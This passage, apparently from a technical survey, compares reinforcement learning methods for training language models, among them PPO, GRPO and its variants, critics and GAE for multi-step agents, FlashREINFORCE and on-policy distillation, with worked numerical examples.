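|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, GRPO (2024) | Clipped objective | Group average | Clipping, with little effect at one update per batch |
| ByteDance, DAPO (2025) | Clipped objective | Group average | Clipping with a higher upper limit |
| ByteDance, VAPO (2025) | Clipped objective | Learned critic | Clipping with a higher upper limit |
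| StepFun, Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025) | Clipped objective | Learned critic | Clipping, with little effect at one update per batch |
| Mistral, Magistral (2025) | Clipped objective | Group average | Clipping with a higher upper limit |
| MiniMax, CISPO (2025) | Weighted log-probability | Group average | Cap on each token's weight |
| Alibaba's Qwen team, GSPO (2025) | Clipped objective for whole responses | Group average | Clipping of the geometric mean |
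| Z.AI, SAO for GLM-5.2 (2026) | Weighted log-probability | Learned critic | Tokens outside a set range dropped |

All eight of these losses contain a probability ratio, and six clip it in some form. Five have no critic, so they don't use GAE either. Only some of the recipes keep PPO's repeated updates on each batch. MiniMax made 16 policy updates per batch, while DeepSeek, StepFun and Mistral made one.

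The ratio's purpose has also changed. In the 2017 version of PPO, it allowed training on one batch hundreds of times. In asynchronous training, it mostly corrects for responses from an older version of the model or from slightly different software. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an earlier Z.AI model, describes this use in coding, terminal and search tasks, including more than 10,000 software engineering environments. The developers used the same ratio as SAO, measured against the probability that the generation software had recorded, with both an upper and a lower limit.

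Such a ratio is meaningful only if the generator and the trainer use the same tokens. If the generator passes on plain text and the trainer splits it into tokens again, a word generated as "token" and "izer" might become "tok" and "enizer". The recorded probabilities would then belong to tokens that are no longer in the sequence. GLM-5's developers avoided this by passing the original tokens to the trainer.

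Other developers have adopted similar rules. In their experiments, Wei and colleagues use a loss that also drops every token outside a set range, and they name as precedents INTELLECT-3, a model from Prime Intellect, and a method called IcePop.

### Dominant and abandoned at once

Whether PPO has been replaced depends on the definition of PPO. In 2026, Qi and colleagues call it the "de facto standard" for language models, but they define it by its ratio-clipping loss, so GRPO counts as PPO. Wei and colleagues, writing in the same year, reserve the name for the version with a critic and GAE, and they describe critics as largely abandoned.

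Two papers that both argue for critics also describe PPO's standing differently. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) calls PPO and its variants the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, and explains that the variants differ in how they compute the advantage. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) says the field has converged on replacing PPO's value network with an average over several samples. PPO is now a minority method in open work if the name covers only the version with a value network, but it has remained the standard method if the name also covers the variants.

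A third term, RLHF, adds to the confusion. The technical survey also reports that RLHF "remains dominant for alignment", but this claim concerns where the reward comes from. A developer can train on human preferences with DPO, RLOO or GRPO without running PPO in either sense.

### Critics for long agent tasks

The critic has returned most clearly in training agents that take many steps with tools. Hou and colleagues use a critic in SAO partly to avoid waiting for the slowest response in a group, and partly because some environments allow only one attempt at each prompt. A model learning from live requests, for example, may have no second response to compare with the first. The researchers tested this case in a simulated setting where the environment kept changing.

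They had to adapt GAE to tool use. A transcript alternates between text that the model wrote and text that came back from a tool, and the critic has no good reason to predict values in the middle of a tool's output. SAO therefore connects the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next:

$$\delta = R_t + \gamma V(a_{i+1,\,\mathrm{first}}) - V(a_{i,\,\mathrm{last}}).$$

Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 at the end of a command and 0.8 when the model starts its next action, after reading 300 tokens of output. With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward in between, the command's last token has a one-step error of 0.3. If GAE included the output tokens, with $\lambda = 0.99$, the first error after the output would count toward that token's advantage with a weight of only about 0.05. Skipping the output raises the weight to 0.99. Hou and colleagues also tried one value per step instead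 of one per token, which worked less well.

The critic also had to be trained carefully because its gradients were much larger than the policy's. The excess came mainly from the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, so Hou and colleagues froze those layers and trained only the rest. With the same rule for dropping tokens, SAO and GRPO performed about equally for the first 400 steps and SAO pulled ahead only after that, so a shorter comparison would have shown no benefit from the critic.

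*T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, stays closer to the original PPO. It uses a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 and a separate critic as large as the policy, and it also clips the critic's predictions. Because $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, predicting the final score from an unfinished transcript. The developers first ran one training pass over TMax-15K, the set of terminal tasks that Wei and colleagues also used, and kept only the critic. At each step of the main run, they update the critic first but train the policy using the predictions the critic made before that update, so that the baseline is not already fitted to the outcomes it is compared with.

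Wei and colleagues found similar results in their own terminal experiments, where the critic helped most with small batches. They also cite earlier comparisons that found PPO stronger than GRPO for agents that act over several turns. The evidence is consistent, but few of these results come from large released models, with GLM-5.2 the main exception.

### New kinds of critic

Other work in 2026 tries to build a better critic for reasoning. *Unlocking the Critic* calls this a "counter-current" to the general practice, and it does seem to be a much smaller body of work.

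*Bringing Value Models Back* replaces the usual critic, whose output layer gives a single number, with one that generates text to arrive at its estimate. The researchers trained both kinds to fit the same fixed value function until neither improved. The generative critic gained more from a larger model and was less sensitive to randomness. Using the average reward of eight responses as the prediction for every partial response approximated the true values poorly. In reinforcement learning, the methods with critics needed fewer samples than those without, and the generative critic performed best in the long run. But generating text for each estimate takes far more computation than outputting a number, so using fewer samples doesn't by itself reduce total computation.

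*Start Classifying* (2026) makes a smaller change by treating value prediction as classification. The critic learns probabilities for a set of possible values instead of a single number trained by squared error. The policy's loss and the rest of the recipe stay the same. Wei and colleagues list several attempts to make critics safer or use fewer resources, including a critic that shares most of its network with the policy and a method that switches between a learned and a sampled baseline depending on how much of the return the critic explains.

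*Unlocking the Critic* gives the critic a new role as a learned reward model. The researchers took a policy and a critic from an ordinary PPO run on maths, froze the critic, and calibrated its predictions. They then continued training with those predictions as the only reward, without a program to check the answers. When they used the predictions as a continuous reward, performance at first rose above that of PPO with checked answers and then fell back. Early RLHF summarizers also improved and then got worse when researchers trained them too hard against a learned reward model.

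### One response per prompt without a critic

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, argue that a method with one response per prompt doesn't need a learned baseline, contrary to what the argument for critics in asynchronous training assumes. Their method, developed at NVIDIA, subtracts the average reward of the whole batch, limits how far the policy may drift over a response, and averages the loss so that long failed responses don't dominate the update. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 6,000 updates on samples up to four policy versions old, and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts did so for 1,450 updates with a lag of eight versions.

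A batch average is a crude baseline because it ignores the difficulty of each prompt. In the earlier example of problems with success rates of 90% and 10%, it left an average squared advantage of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for an exact critic, so the batch would have to be about 2.8 times as large to match the critic's noise level. Using the batch average may still be worthwhile if it removes a second network and its pretraining.

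Hou and colleagues' results fit less well with this. When they replaced the critic with an average of recent rewards for each prompt, accuracy fell far short of SAO's. But the NVIDIA researchers used a different baseline, the batch average, which they report is stable only with their way of averaging the loss. They also report that the common alternatives to each component degrade training or make it collapse. Their runs show that single-response training can remain stable without a critic, but a direct comparison is needed to tell whether it is as accurate as SAO.

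### Distillation instead of a reward

The most recent replacement, *on-policy distillation*, removes the reward. The model in training, called the student, writes a response, and a stronger teacher model computes its own probabilities for each next token. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two models at every position. Because the student receives a separate signal for each token, there is no end-of-response reward to divide among tokens and no need for a critic or a group of sampled responses.

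Developers can estimate the divergence between student and teacher from the sampled token alone or compute it over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible next tokens, and the teacher assigns them 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. The KL divergence of the student from the teacher is 0.16, but the estimate from a single token is −0.34, 0.18 or 1.39, depending on which token is sampled. PPO's ratio is an unreliable measure of policy change for the same reason, since it also uses only the sampled token.

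According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek used teachers' scores for the full vocabulary in training DeepSeek-V4. Storing a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position would take a great deal of memory, so the developers stored the teacher's last internal state, which has far fewer numbers, and reconstructed the scores from it when needed. They also loaded each teacher's weights only on demand.

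Lambert's textbook lists the standard training recipes in sequence, with a shift to this kind of distillation and to agents coming after DeepSeek R1. Distillation requires a teacher that is already better at the task, so it can replace a round of reinforcement learning for the student but doesn't settle how to train the teacher.
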